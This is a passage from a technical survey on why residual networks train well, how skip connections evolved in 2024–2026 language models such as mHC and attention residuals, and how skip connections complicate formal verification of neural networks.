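The path-length measurements are more informative about training. A path through a 54-block network can enter any number of the residual branches, from none to all 54, and more than 95% of paths enter between 19 and 35. To measure how much gradient paths of each length carry, Veit and colleagues picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient only through the branches of those blocks and only through the shortcuts of the others, and measured its size at the input. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k and found that the size fell roughly exponentially with k. They then multiplied the size by the number of paths of each length and concluded that almost all the gradient comes from paths that enter 5 to 17 branches, which are only 0.45% of all paths. This range is approximate because the multiplication ignores cancellation between the contributions of different paths.

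They then trained a network from scratch with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active in each batch, which makes the typical path about 11.5 blocks long. Its test error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant. So a network can be trained without the long paths, although leaving out blocks at random may also have helped by reducing overfitting.

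Veit and colleagues conclude that residual networks avoid vanishing gradients by supplying short paths, not by preserving the gradient through their whole depth. This contradicts how He and colleagues had presented the networks' success, as the result of "going deeper", but it does not contradict their algebra, in which the direct term is the shortest path.

Path counts explain much less without gradient measurements. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) defines a network's effective depth as the average length of its paths. A residual block with two layers has one path of length 2 and one of length 0, so its effective depth is 1, half that of two plain layers. By this measure, a 110-layer residual network has an effective depth of about 56. But plain networks with 56 layers suffered from degradation in 2015, so halving the effective depth cannot fully explain why residual networks are trainable.

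### Gradients that agree with each other

A training step averages the gradients from a batch of images. If the gradients for different images point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, even when each one is a normal size. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) argue that this cancellation is the problem in deep plain networks. That would explain why the 2015 measurements found nothing wrong.

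"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (2017) first examined untrained networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so its value at one input did not help predict its value at the next. In a 50-layer residual network, the derivatives at neighbouring inputs were still partly correlated.

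Under simple assumptions, the gradients for two different inputs become less correlated with each layer. The assumptions are that each neuron is active, meaning that its ReLU has a positive input, for half of all inputs, and that for any two inputs it is active for both a quarter of the time. Only half of the neurons that are active for one input are then also active for the other, so each layer halves the covariance between the two gradients. Standard starting weights keep the variance of each gradient at 1, so after L layers the correlation is 1/2^L.

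In a residual block the shortcut is open for every input. It adds 1 to both multipliers, so each block multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. The correlation after L blocks is therefore (3/4)^L. This declines more slowly than 1/2^L but still exponentially, and after 50 blocks the correlation is below one in a million. By this calculation, shortcuts alone let a network be about 2.4 times as deep before its gradients become as uncorrelated as those of a network without shortcuts.

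Batch normalization makes a much bigger difference in networks with shortcuts. Balduzzi and colleagues show that with both, the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Their model predicts a correlation of about 0.1 for a 100-layer residual network, or about 0.7 if the branches are also multiplied by 0.1. For a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10.

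"The Shattered Gradients Problem" tested whether shattered gradients cause the training failures by preventing shattering without shortcuts. It replaced each ReLU with a pair, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and gave the two halves opposite starting weights, W and −W. Since W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx, the network starts out as a linear function, whose gradient is the same for every input. Training then makes the two halves diverge, which makes the network nonlinear. On CIFAR-10, plain networks of this kind with up to 198 layers did about as well as residual networks, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights got steadily worse with depth.

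This is good evidence that shortcuts are one solution among several. It is less clear that correlation was the decisive factor, because the special networks, unlike the ordinary ones, also started with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the size of a signal exactly. Balduzzi and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and they expect shattering to decrease after the start of training, the only stage their theorems cover.

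### Small branches at the start of training

If shortcuts alone only roughly double the usable depth, batch normalization must contribute something else. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) and *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) traced this contribution to the size of the residual branches.

Standard starting weights are chosen so that a layer's output has the same variance as its input. That works in a plain network. In a residual block, the random branch output is uncorrelated with the shortcut, so their variances add:

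Var(x + F(x)) = Var(x) + Var(F(x)) = 2 · Var(x)

Every block doubles the variance. After 54 blocks, the variance has grown by a factor of 2^54, about 1.8 × 10^16, and typical values are 2^27, or about 134 million, times larger than at the input. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues prove that when the class scores grow this large, the gradients of certain layers must also be large. The identity path does not help much, because the original input it carries intact makes up only 1 part in 2^54 of the final variance.

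Batch normalization inside the branch rescales the branch's input to variance 1, so the branch's output also has a variance of about 1, however large the values on the shortcut have become. The variance on the main path then grows as 1, 2, 3 and so on, instead of doubling with each block. In block l, the branch contributes only 1/(l + 1) of the output's variance. Most blocks in a deep network therefore start training close to the identity, and after 54 blocks the original input still accounts for 1/55 of the variance.

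If this is why normalization helps, shrinking the branches directly should work equally well. De and Smith removed batch normalization and multiplied each branch's output by a single learned number α, a method they call SkipInit. They trained networks of three depths on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, tuning the step size separately for each. The table gives the test accuracy, where d is the number of blocks.

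| Method | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalization, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalization, α starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No normalization, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| No normalization, block output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

The last row shows that keeping the forward signal at a stable size is not enough. Dividing each block's output by √2 cancels the doubling exactly, so the values no longer explode, but the 1,000-layer network still does not train. The division also shrinks the shortcut to 0.71 of its value in every block, so over 54 blocks the direct signal falls to less than a hundred-millionth, as in the scaling experiments of He and colleagues. Balduzzi and colleagues had calculated that the same division leaves the correlation of the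 gradients at (3/4)^L. Their analysis and the direct-path analysis both predict the failure.

Hongyi Zhang and colleagues designed their method, Fixup, to meet a different requirement, that one training step should change the network's output by an amount that does not depend on depth. They show that updates to different branches change the output in highly correlated directions, so each of L branches should contribute about 1/L of the total change. For two-layer branches, this means multiplying the usual starting weights by 1/√L. They also set the last layer of every branch to zero, so that each block initially outputs an exact copy of its input, and add a few scalar biases and multipliers.

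With Fixup, a 10,000-layer network matched one with batch normalization, but the comparison covered only one pass through CIFAR-10 because longer runs required too much computation. On ImageNet, a Fixup network needed extra regularization to match a well-tuned network with normalization.

The small-branch explanation fits much of the earlier evidence and explains some of it. Deleting a block does little harm if the block is close to the identity, though the calculation covers only the start of training, and Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from trained networks. Small branches also make long paths weak, since a path through many branches is multiplied by a small factor at each one. Normalization placed on the shortcut should be harmful, because it then no longer shrinks the branch relative to the shortcut. He and colleagues had seen error rise with this placement, and De and Smith could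 not train very deep networks that used it.

These experiments challenge the idea that a clean identity path is sufficient, because the α = 1 network in the table has one and still fails at 100 layers. They also challenge the common view that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing larger training steps. De and Smith found that with small batches, networks with and without normalization do best at similar step sizes, yet the normalized ones are more accurate. SkipInit does not provide every benefit of normalization. It was slightly less accurate than batch normalization at every depth, and the gap was wider with large batches.

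### Smoother loss surfaces

Training a network can be pictured as searching for a low point in a landscape, where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) drew two-dimensional slices of this landscape in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They trained a network, chose two random directions in weight space, and plotted the loss as they moved the weights away from the trained solution along both directions.

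Such plots can mislead, because multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged but makes its landscape look different. Li and colleagues therefore scaled the random directions to match the norm of each kernel in the trained network.

For a 20-layer network, the slices looked smooth with or without shortcuts. At 56 layers without shortcuts, the surface became chaotic, with large regions where the downhill direction did not lead towards the solution, and at 110 layers it was worse. With shortcuts, the region around the solution had almost the same shape at 110 layers as at 20. The errors on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern:

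| Layers | Training error, with shortcuts | Training error, without | Test error, with shortcuts | Test error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29% | 0.56% | 7.37% | 8.18% |
| 56 | 0.05% | 0.70% | 5.89% | 10.83% |
| 110 | 0.04% | 8.73% | 5.79% | 16.44% |

The 56- and 110-layer networks without shortcuts needed a tenth of the initial step size used for the others. With the normal step size, the 56-layer network ended with a training error of 6.49% instead of 0.70%. In 2015, a 110-layer network without shortcuts never got below 60% error, so some of the original gap probably came from the training settings, although a large gap remains after the adjustment.

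Li and colleagues suggest that a chaotic loss surface could prevent training when the starting point lies outside the smooth bowl around the solution. Networks typically start with a loss below 2.5. In the residual networks, the bowl extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so a random starting point probably lies inside it. In the deep plain networks, the bowl is shallower, and training starts in the chaotic region outside it. Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer plain network at all, even with very small steps.

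The plots show only two directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and Li and colleagues point out that a surface can look convex in those two and still curve downwards in others. They checked by computing the most negative and most positive curvature of the full loss at each plotted point, and found very little negative curvature in the regions that looked smooth. The plots are therefore a fair description, but they do not show the cause. Wider networks also had smooth surfaces, so smoothness is not specific to shortcuts. The finding is compatible with shattered gradients, since a surface whose gradient changes erratically from place to place would look chaotic.

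### A residual network as steps along a curve

Euler's method, an old way of solving differential equations, also uses the formula x + F(x). An equation dx/dt = f(x, t) specifies how fast x changes at each moment. The method approximates the solution in short steps of length h, replacing x with x + h · f(x, t) each time. Each step has the form of a residual block with F = h · f, and time corresponds to depth.

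For example, the equation dx/dt = x with x = 1 at time 0 has the solution e ≈ 2.718 at time 1. Ten steps of length 0.1, one per block, give 1.1^10 ≈ 2.594, and 100 steps of length 0.01 give about 2.705. Adding blocks brings the result closer to the exact solution only because each block takes a smaller step. Without the factor of 0.1, each of the ten blocks doubles its input, and the result is 2^10 = 1,024.

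So a deep residual network can approach a differential equation only if its branches shrink as the depth grows, for example in proportion to 1/L. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) explains a second condition, on the weights. If the weights of all blocks come from one fixed, bounded function of depth, and the activation function is smooth, standard results on Euler's method guarantee that the network follows the equation's solution as closely as desired, given enough blocks.

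Learned weights are harder to analyze, because a 50-block network and a 100-block network trained separately may not learn weights that sample the same function of depth. The results that Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe assume either that the ideal weights change at a limited rate with depth or that training penalizes differences between neighbouring layers. Avelin and Nyström (2019) avoided this difficulty in *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with Constant Weights* by giving every block the same weights. They proved that the training process converges to that of the differential equation, with an error proportional to 1/N for N blocks, provided training penalizes large weights and limits their effect.

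An ordinary ResNet satisfies none of these conditions exactly. Its blocks have separate weights that start out random and unrelated, and its formula has no factor of 1/L. Avelin and Nyström add that the pre-activation block is an Euler step, but the original 2015 block is not obviously one because it applies a ReLU after the addition. Random weights also need a different scale. A sum of L unrelated terms grows only as √L, so branches of size 1/√L keep the total stable, as in SkipInit. The smooth limit needs branches of size 1/L because its terms point the same way and their sum grows as L.

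The differential-equation view is therefore better understood as a tool than as an explanation of why ResNets train. Designers have used it to derive new architectures from other step-by-step methods, and to build neural ODEs, which replace the stack of blocks with an equation that a numerical solver works through. It also gives mathematicians a simpler object to analyse, but a proof about the equation applies to a particular finite network only if the difference between the two has also been bounded.

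### Theory from 2026

Recent work has relaxed the conditions on the weights. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) reports that earlier analyses let depth and branch width grow together but kept the number of values on the main path fixed, and it studies what happens when this number grows too. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) proves a limit in which depth, branch width and the sizes of the input, main path and output all become large. With branches scaled by 1/depth, ordinary gradient descent from random starting weights converges to gradient descent on a "mean" differential equation. In this equation, the branch at each depth is an average over a continuous distribution of neurons, whose starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian.

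This removes one objection to the differential-equation view, since blocks with unrelated random weights can still have a smooth average effect. The view still requires the 1/depth factor, which the standard ResNet does not have.

*Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) analyses an untrained network through the eigenvalues of a matrix built from its derivatives, and uses the largest and smallest eigenvalues to bound how well training can do. Shortcuts allow the largest eigenvalue to grow with depth. In experiments they also keep the smallest from vanishing, but this has not yet been proved. The paper presents its account as an addition to the explanation based on vanishing gradients, and suggests that shortcuts help a network reach a trainable state quickly.

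*Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) likewise treats the identity, path and differential-equation views as complementary, and applies the idea of a shortcut to the training method. Muon is an optimizer, a rule for updating weights, that replaces each update to a weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Giving a linear layer an identity shortcut has the same effect as adding the identity matrix to its weights, and Muon similarly adds an orthogonal matrix. In a two-layer linear network with 64 neurons per layer, using Muon on the first layer reduced the number of training steps from 13,054 to 11,535. Huang presents the comparison with shortcuts as an analogy, and an experiment on a small linear network cannot show that it explains Muon's success on large nonlinear ones.

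The most exact of the new results comes from *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026), which studies a network with a single number as input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained to separate two classes with the smallest possible weights. The shortcut adds a straight-line function of the input, ax + b, to the output and is not penalized by the objective. Adding it does not change which functions are optimal, but it makes every point where training could settle with all the examples correctly classified a global optimum. In 2015, He and colleagues had inferred from their experiments that shortcuts help the search for good weights rather than enlarge what a network can express. The 2026 result proves this in one setting. The proof does not extend to deep networks, where the evidence still comes mainly from experiments and from calculations about the start of training.

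## 2017 to 2026: how widely residual connections are used, and why that matters for verification

Residual connections spread far beyond image classifiers after 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer. A transformer for text splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Every layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights come from softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each token separately with a small network, much like the branch of a residual block.

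### Two additions in every transformer layer

Each sublayer is a residual branch, so a layer contains two additions. If x is a token's vector at the start of the layer, most current models compute

a = x + Attention(Norm(x))

y = a + FeedForward(Norm(a))

Attention also reads the vectors of other tokens, which the formula leaves out. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies the results by learned factors. For example, the vector (6, 8) has a root mean square of about 7.07, so the division gives (0.85, 1.13). Batch normalization becomes a fixed linear map after training, but RMSNorm computes a new divisor for every input, so it stays nonlinear and a verifier has to bound the division.

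The transformer of 2017 normalized after the addition instead, computing Norm(x + F(x)) for each sublayer. This order, known as post-norm, puts the normalization on the main path. If a branch's output early in training is as large as its input and unrelated to it, the sum is √2 times as large as the input, and normalizing it divides the shortcut's contribution by √2. At that rate, 1/64 of the direct signal would remain after the 12 sublayers of a six-layer transformer, and about 4 parts in 10^15 after 96 sublayers. De and Smith found that the same division by √2 kept a 1,000-layer image network from training.

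The two equations above use pre-norm, which leaves the main path alone, as the 2016 pre-activation block does. Most transformers since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, have used it, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes it as the placement in modern models. DeepNorm, one of the remedies for signal loss in post-norm, multiplies the shortcut by a constant before the addition. With a constant of 3 and the same assumptions, each sublayer keeps 95% of the direct signal instead of 71%, and about 0.6% remains after 96 sublayers.

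Unrolling the pre-norm formula gives the same kind of sum as in a ResNet. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) writes the input to each sublayer as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, because every sublayer reads from and adds its output to it. A model with 27 layers makes 54 such additions.

The running sum grows with depth, which is a drawback because normalization gives every branch an input of the same size. A later sublayer must therefore learn to produce larger outputs to have the same influence as an earlier one. The Kimi Team, a group at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measured this growth in a trained 27-layer model and also found disproportionately large gradients in the earliest layers. *Attention Residuals* notes that earlier work had removed a significant fraction of a language model's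 layers with little loss of quality. Veit and colleagues had seen something similar when they deleted blocks from a ResNet.

### ResNets in use, and skip connections in use

In April 2025 the journal *Nature* analysed the most-cited papers of the century. Victoria Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the ResNet paper came first and could become the most cited of all time within five years. The University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* says the ranking used five large citation databases. The paper on AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, came eighth.

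But citation counts don't measure how many networks are in use. A researcher may cite the paper because an experiment runs ResNet-50, a new image model needs a baseline, or a transformer uses residual connections. The ranking is therefore much better evidence of how widely the idea has spread than of how many ResNets are used in hospitals, cars or factories. Convolutional residual networks have also been used outside image classification. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used one to choose moves and judge positions.

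The designs of current models are direct evidence of how widely skip connections in general are used. Huang describes them as a core design principle across convolutional networks and transformers, and the Kimi Team calls them the de facto building block of modern language models. Developers of the leading closed models publish few architectural details, but developers of open models publish theirs, and the large 2026 models discussed below all keep some form of the additive path.

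ResNets and transformers share little besides the residual addition. A trained ResNet consists of convolutions, ReLUs, fixed linear rescaling, pooling and sums. A transformer also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, applies softmax and divides by a vector's size, so a verifier that works well on ResNets can do only part of what is needed to bound a transformer's outputs.

### Several streams instead of one

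For about a decade, engineers changed the branches many times and left the shortcut itself mostly alone. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single residual stream with n parallel ones, usually four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, and DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, describe the update, which in the notation of the second report is

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

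X_l is a table with one row per stream. A_l holds n weights that combine the streams into one input for the branch, and C_l holds n weights that distribute the branch's output among the streams. B_l is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams on the skip path. With one stream and all three set to 1, the formula is an ordinary residual block. If two streams have the values 4 and 0, and A = (0.5, 0.5), the branch receives 2. If the branch then returns 1, C = (1, 0.5), and B leaves the streams unchanged, the new values are 5 and 0.5.

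The wider stream gives the model more room to carry information between layers without widening the compute-heavy branches. In an early ablation by Xie and colleagues, hyper-connections lowered the training loss by 0.027, and mixing alone, with fixed weights for reading and writing, lowered it by 0.022. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, and a reduction of 0.027 means the model assigns the correct token about 3% more probability on average.

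Mixing also brings back the problem that identity shortcuts had solved. The direct path from an early layer to a late one now multiplies the signal by every B in between. Take

B = [1.1 0.1; 0.1 1.1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each row and column adds up to 1.2, so every layer multiplies the total of the two streams by 1.2. After 50 layers the factor is about 9,100. In a model with 27 billion parameters (mostly weights), Xie and colleagues measured a worst-case gain of about 3,000 along the skip path, where an identity path has a gain of 1. The loss of this model jumped unexpectedly after about 12,000 training steps, and the gradients became unstable at the same time.

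Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires B to be doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. For example,

B = [0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9]

turns the values 4 and 0 into 3.6 and 0.4, and their total is still 4. Multiplying two doubly stochastic matrices gives another one, so the total is safe at any depth, and no such matrix can increase a signal's overall size. To find B, the program starts from positive numbers and alternately rescales the columns and the rows so that they add up to 1. It stops after 20 rounds, which leaves a small error. The largest gain in the 27-billion-parameter model fell from about 3,000 to about 1.6.

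Xie and colleagues describe this as restoring the identity mapping, but the constraint preserves only the average of the streams. The matrix in the last example multiplies the difference between the two streams by 0.8 each time, so almost none of it would be left after 50 layers. Sublayers can add new differences, but the old ones fade unless the model learns matrices close to the identity.

The 27-billion-parameter model's final training loss was 0.021 lower with mHC than with ordinary residual connections. It scored 51.0 instead of 43.8 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 63.4 instead of 59.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With unconstrained hyper-connections, it scored 48.9 on BBH and 63.0 on MMLU, so most of the improvement came from the additional streams, and the constraint mainly made training stable. Training with mHC took 6.7% longer than with ordinary residual connections.

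DeepSeek then used mHC in its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism and the optimizer in V4, so the models' scores do not isolate the effect of the new skip path. Raschka reports in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* that GLM-5.3-Flash, another 2026 language model, has the same kind of residual path, with four streams.

### The identity returns

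Later experiments suggest that constrained mixing contributes little. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter language model with different skip paths. The table gives the loss and the average score on five benchmarks.

| Skip path | Mixing matrix B | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | none, one stream | 1.678 | 52.4 |
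| Original hyper-connections | unconstrained | 1.660 | 55.8 |
| mHC without its constraint | unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| mHC | doubly stochastic | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| mHC without mixing | identity | 1.660 | 55.4 |

All four designs with several streams clearly beat the ordinary residual connection, and the differences among them are small. Replacing the constrained matrix with the identity raised the loss by only 0.001 and slightly raised the average score. The ablation in which mixing brought most of the gain held the weights for reading and writing fixed, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this result. Xiangdong Zhang and colleagues found that learned reading and writing without mixing does about as well as mHC, and so does unconstrained mixing with fixed reading and writing.

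The SimpleHC paper recommends dropping the mixing. Each stream then has an identity shortcut again, and its value is the initial value plus a weighted sum of branch outputs, with no chain of matrices that could make it explode. The paper also reports that mHC adds less than 1% to the arithmetic but added between 7% and 27% to training time in its setup, because the hardware has to read and write the wide stream at every sublayer. SimpleHC computes the weights for four sublayers from a single reading of the stream and adds 2.4% at the largest size tested.

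Two companies had already taken the same direction. Tencent's Hy4 preview uses hyper-connections with the identity in place of B. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with four streams, a learned gate for reading them and no mixing matrix. When the team tested stability by training at four times the best step size, the previous design's loss spiked frequently and the new design's did not. Several parts of the recipe had changed, but the team also ran a separate comparison that varied only the gate and identified it as a key contributor.

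### Learned weights over earlier layers

Moonshot's alternative to hyper-connections changes the sum instead of widening the stream. Attention residuals give each earlier output its own weight:

h_l = α_0 v_0 + α_1 v_1 + … + α_{l−1} v_{l−1}

Here h_l is the input to sublayer l, v_0 is the token's initial vector and v_i is the output of sublayer i. Each sublayer has a learned vector w_l. The model takes the dot product of w_l with each earlier v_i, after normalizing v_i, to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into the weights. The w_l start at zero, so when training begins every earlier output has the same weight and the sublayer receives their average instead of a growing total.

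In the scaled shortcuts that failed in 2016, the scaling factors multiplied along the path. With attention residuals, the initial vector also no longer arrives with a weight of 1, but only one weight applies to it, because each sublayer reads every earlier output directly. If the weights are equal, the initial vector still has a weight of 1/55 after 54 sublayers.

Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory in large training runs. The block version therefore adds up outputs as usual within groups of sublayers and applies learned weights only to the group totals. About eight groups preserve most of the benefit. On a 16-layer model, the loss was 1.766 with ordinary residual connections, 1.747 with mHC, 1.746 with the block version and 1.737 with the full version. Across several model sizes, the block version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation.

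The Kimi Team also trained two 48-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ordinary residual connections and one with the block version. The new skip path raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4. The gain on MMLU was much smaller, from 73.5 to 74.6, and the score on a harder version of MMLU stayed at 52.2. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use.

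Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, uses this design. *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) attributes a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency over the model's predecessor to the new architecture and training recipe combined, and gives no separate figure for the skip path. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version, with four transformer layers in each group.

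Hyper-connections and attention residuals bring back the gates that the ResNet had removed. The model computes some of the weights from the current input and multiplies them by values that depend on the same input. This makes the skip path nonlinear, as in a highway layer, even before the signal reaches a branch.

### The argument from prevalence

Researchers who study the verification of residual networks can justify the work by how common the networks are. The argument has four steps:

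1. Most large networks in use today contain skip connections.
2. A verifier that accepts only a chain of layers cannot analyse these networks as they stand.
3. A skip connection changes the computation that a verifier must bound, because the two values it adds depend on the same input.
4. Good results on plain networks therefore need not carry over, and researchers have to test their methods on networks with skip connections.

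The first step is well supported for skip connections and less so for ResNets themselves. The second needs a qualification, because a user can rewrite a residual network as a chain. Each layer of the branch gets extra neurons that copy the block's input x forward, and the last layer adds the copy to the branch's output. If x comes from a ReLU, it is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x is enough to copy it. But in a pre-activation network x can have either sign, so the copy must be ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x can be anywhere in [−1, 1], both ReLUs are unstable, and a verifier that bounds each one separately loses the fact that their difference is exactly x. The rewritten network computes the same function but is larger and harder to bound.

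A single neuron that computes −0.9x, with x in [−1, 1], illustrates the third step. In a plain network, interval arithmetic gives the exact output range, [−0.9, 0.9]. If the same neuron is the branch of a residual block, the output is x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic adds [−1, 1] to [−0.9, 0.9] and returns [−1.9, 1.9], which is 19 times too wide. After five such blocks, the computed upper bound is about 25, while the true maximum is 0.00001. If the branch instead computes +0.9x, the interval [−1.9, 1.9] is exact, so whether a skip connection loosens the bound depends on what the network has learned.

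One objection is that general tools make work on particular architectures unnecessary. Since 2020, some verifiers have accepted any network written as a graph of supported operations, where a skip connection is simply an addition. A method that substitutes backwards through the graph combines the coefficients 1 and −0.9 in the example and finds the exact range. The recent changes to the skip path strengthen the objection, because a technique designed around y = x + F(x) would not cover DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3, while a general tool would only need rules for the new operations.

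However, supporting an operation guarantees sound bounds but not tight ones. Interval arithmetic supports addition, yet its answer in the example is correct but useless. The mixing matrix in mHC is harder, even though a general tool could support the exponentials, sums and divisions needed to compute it. One of its rescaling steps is p/(p + q). If p and q are both between 1 and 3, the true result lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Interval arithmetic divides [1, 3] by [2, 6] and returns a range from about 0.17 to 1.5, which wrongly allows p to exceed p + q. With 20 rounds of such steps in every sublayer, the bounds could easily fail to preserve the fact that the rows add up to 1, which keeps the design stable. A rule written specifically for such matrices could use that fact from the start.

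Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, faces a similar difficulty. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly to models with several.

The objection and the reply are compatible. It makes sense to start with a general tool and test how tight its bounds are on residual networks. The reply justifies special rules only where those tests show that the general ones are too loose.

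For the largest models, the wide use of residual connections is a weaker argument for verification research. CROWN verified networks of just over 10,000 neurons in 2018. The annual verification competition has since included small vision transformers, but a language model with trillions of parameters is far larger. Most of what people want from such a model also has no mathematical definition, so a verifier cannot check it. In practice, this research matters mainly for smaller networks with precise requirements, such as image classifiers that must withstand small perturbations.

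## 2017 to 2019: verifiers built for chains of layers meet skip connections

The first complete verifiers that could handle hundreds of ReLUs worked on small networks with precise requirements. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had trained 45 networks, which fit in 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance and direction of a nearby aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and no skip connections.

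### Where verifiers assumed a chain

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm that searches for numbers satisfying linear equations and bounds. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the input and one for the output. At first the two values may not match, for example with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, and the program repairs such pairs one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two linear cases only after repairing the same pair five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after about 10% of the ReLUs had been split, the tighter bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

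Reluplex took between 2 and 93 seconds on each of eight simple test queries. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three of them within four hours, and the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Realistic properties took much longer. One of them limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computation and ran out of time on the other four.

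*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents Planet, an open-source verifier that combines a solver for true-or-false choices with linear programming. Planet encloses every ReLU in the triangle described earlier and uses the linear constraints on the whole network to rule out combinations of on and off ReLUs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that this relaxation is tighter than the one in Reluplex. Planet's largest test case was a recogniser of handwritten digits with 1,341 nodes, of which only 18 were ReLUs. For one image of a 3, Planet proved in under two minutes that the network could not be made to answer 4 by changing pixels not near the border by up to 8% of the brightness range. When the limit was 12%, it had no answer after four hours.

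Katz and colleagues define the networks their verifier handles as chains, in which the values of layer i are ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i) and V_{i−1} holds the values of the previous layer. Their algorithm does not need this restriction, because a residual addition y = x + F(x) is one more linear equation, and the simplex method accepts equations between any variables. Ehlers instead defines a network as any graph without loops and points out that his verifier, Planet, does not need the graph to be layered. He still described modern architectures as layered, in the sense that every path from input to output has the same length, although ResNets had broken that pattern two years earlier.

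Size was a greater obstacle than skip connections for these complete verifiers. A single layer in the first stage of the 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 16 · 32 · 32 = 16,384 neurons, more than 50 times as many as a whole ACAS Xu network.

The faster, incomplete methods relied more heavily on the network being a chain of layers. Wong, Metzen and colleagues observed in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) that the recent methods of this type applied only to simple feedforward networks without skip connections. In a chain, a program can bound each layer using the layer before it, then discard the older values because no later layer depends on them directly. Methods that substitute linear bounds through the whole network had formulas with a single product of matrices, one for each layer. A skip connection requires the program to keep an older value, and it turns the single product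 into a sum of products.

### The cost of copying a value

A user who rewrites a residual network as a chain has to copy x past the branch, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) if x can have either sign. This copy is exact, but linear bounds on its two ReLUs are not. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, enclose each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). For x in [−1, 1] the slope is ½, and the bounds are

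x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + ½

−x/2 ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −x/2 + ½

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

x − ½ ≤ ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) ≤ x + ½

The verifier now bounds the copy only to within ½. At x = 0 both ReLUs are 0, but the bounds allow one of them to be ½ while the other is 0. Tuning the lower lines cannot remove this error, because the full triangles allow the same combination.

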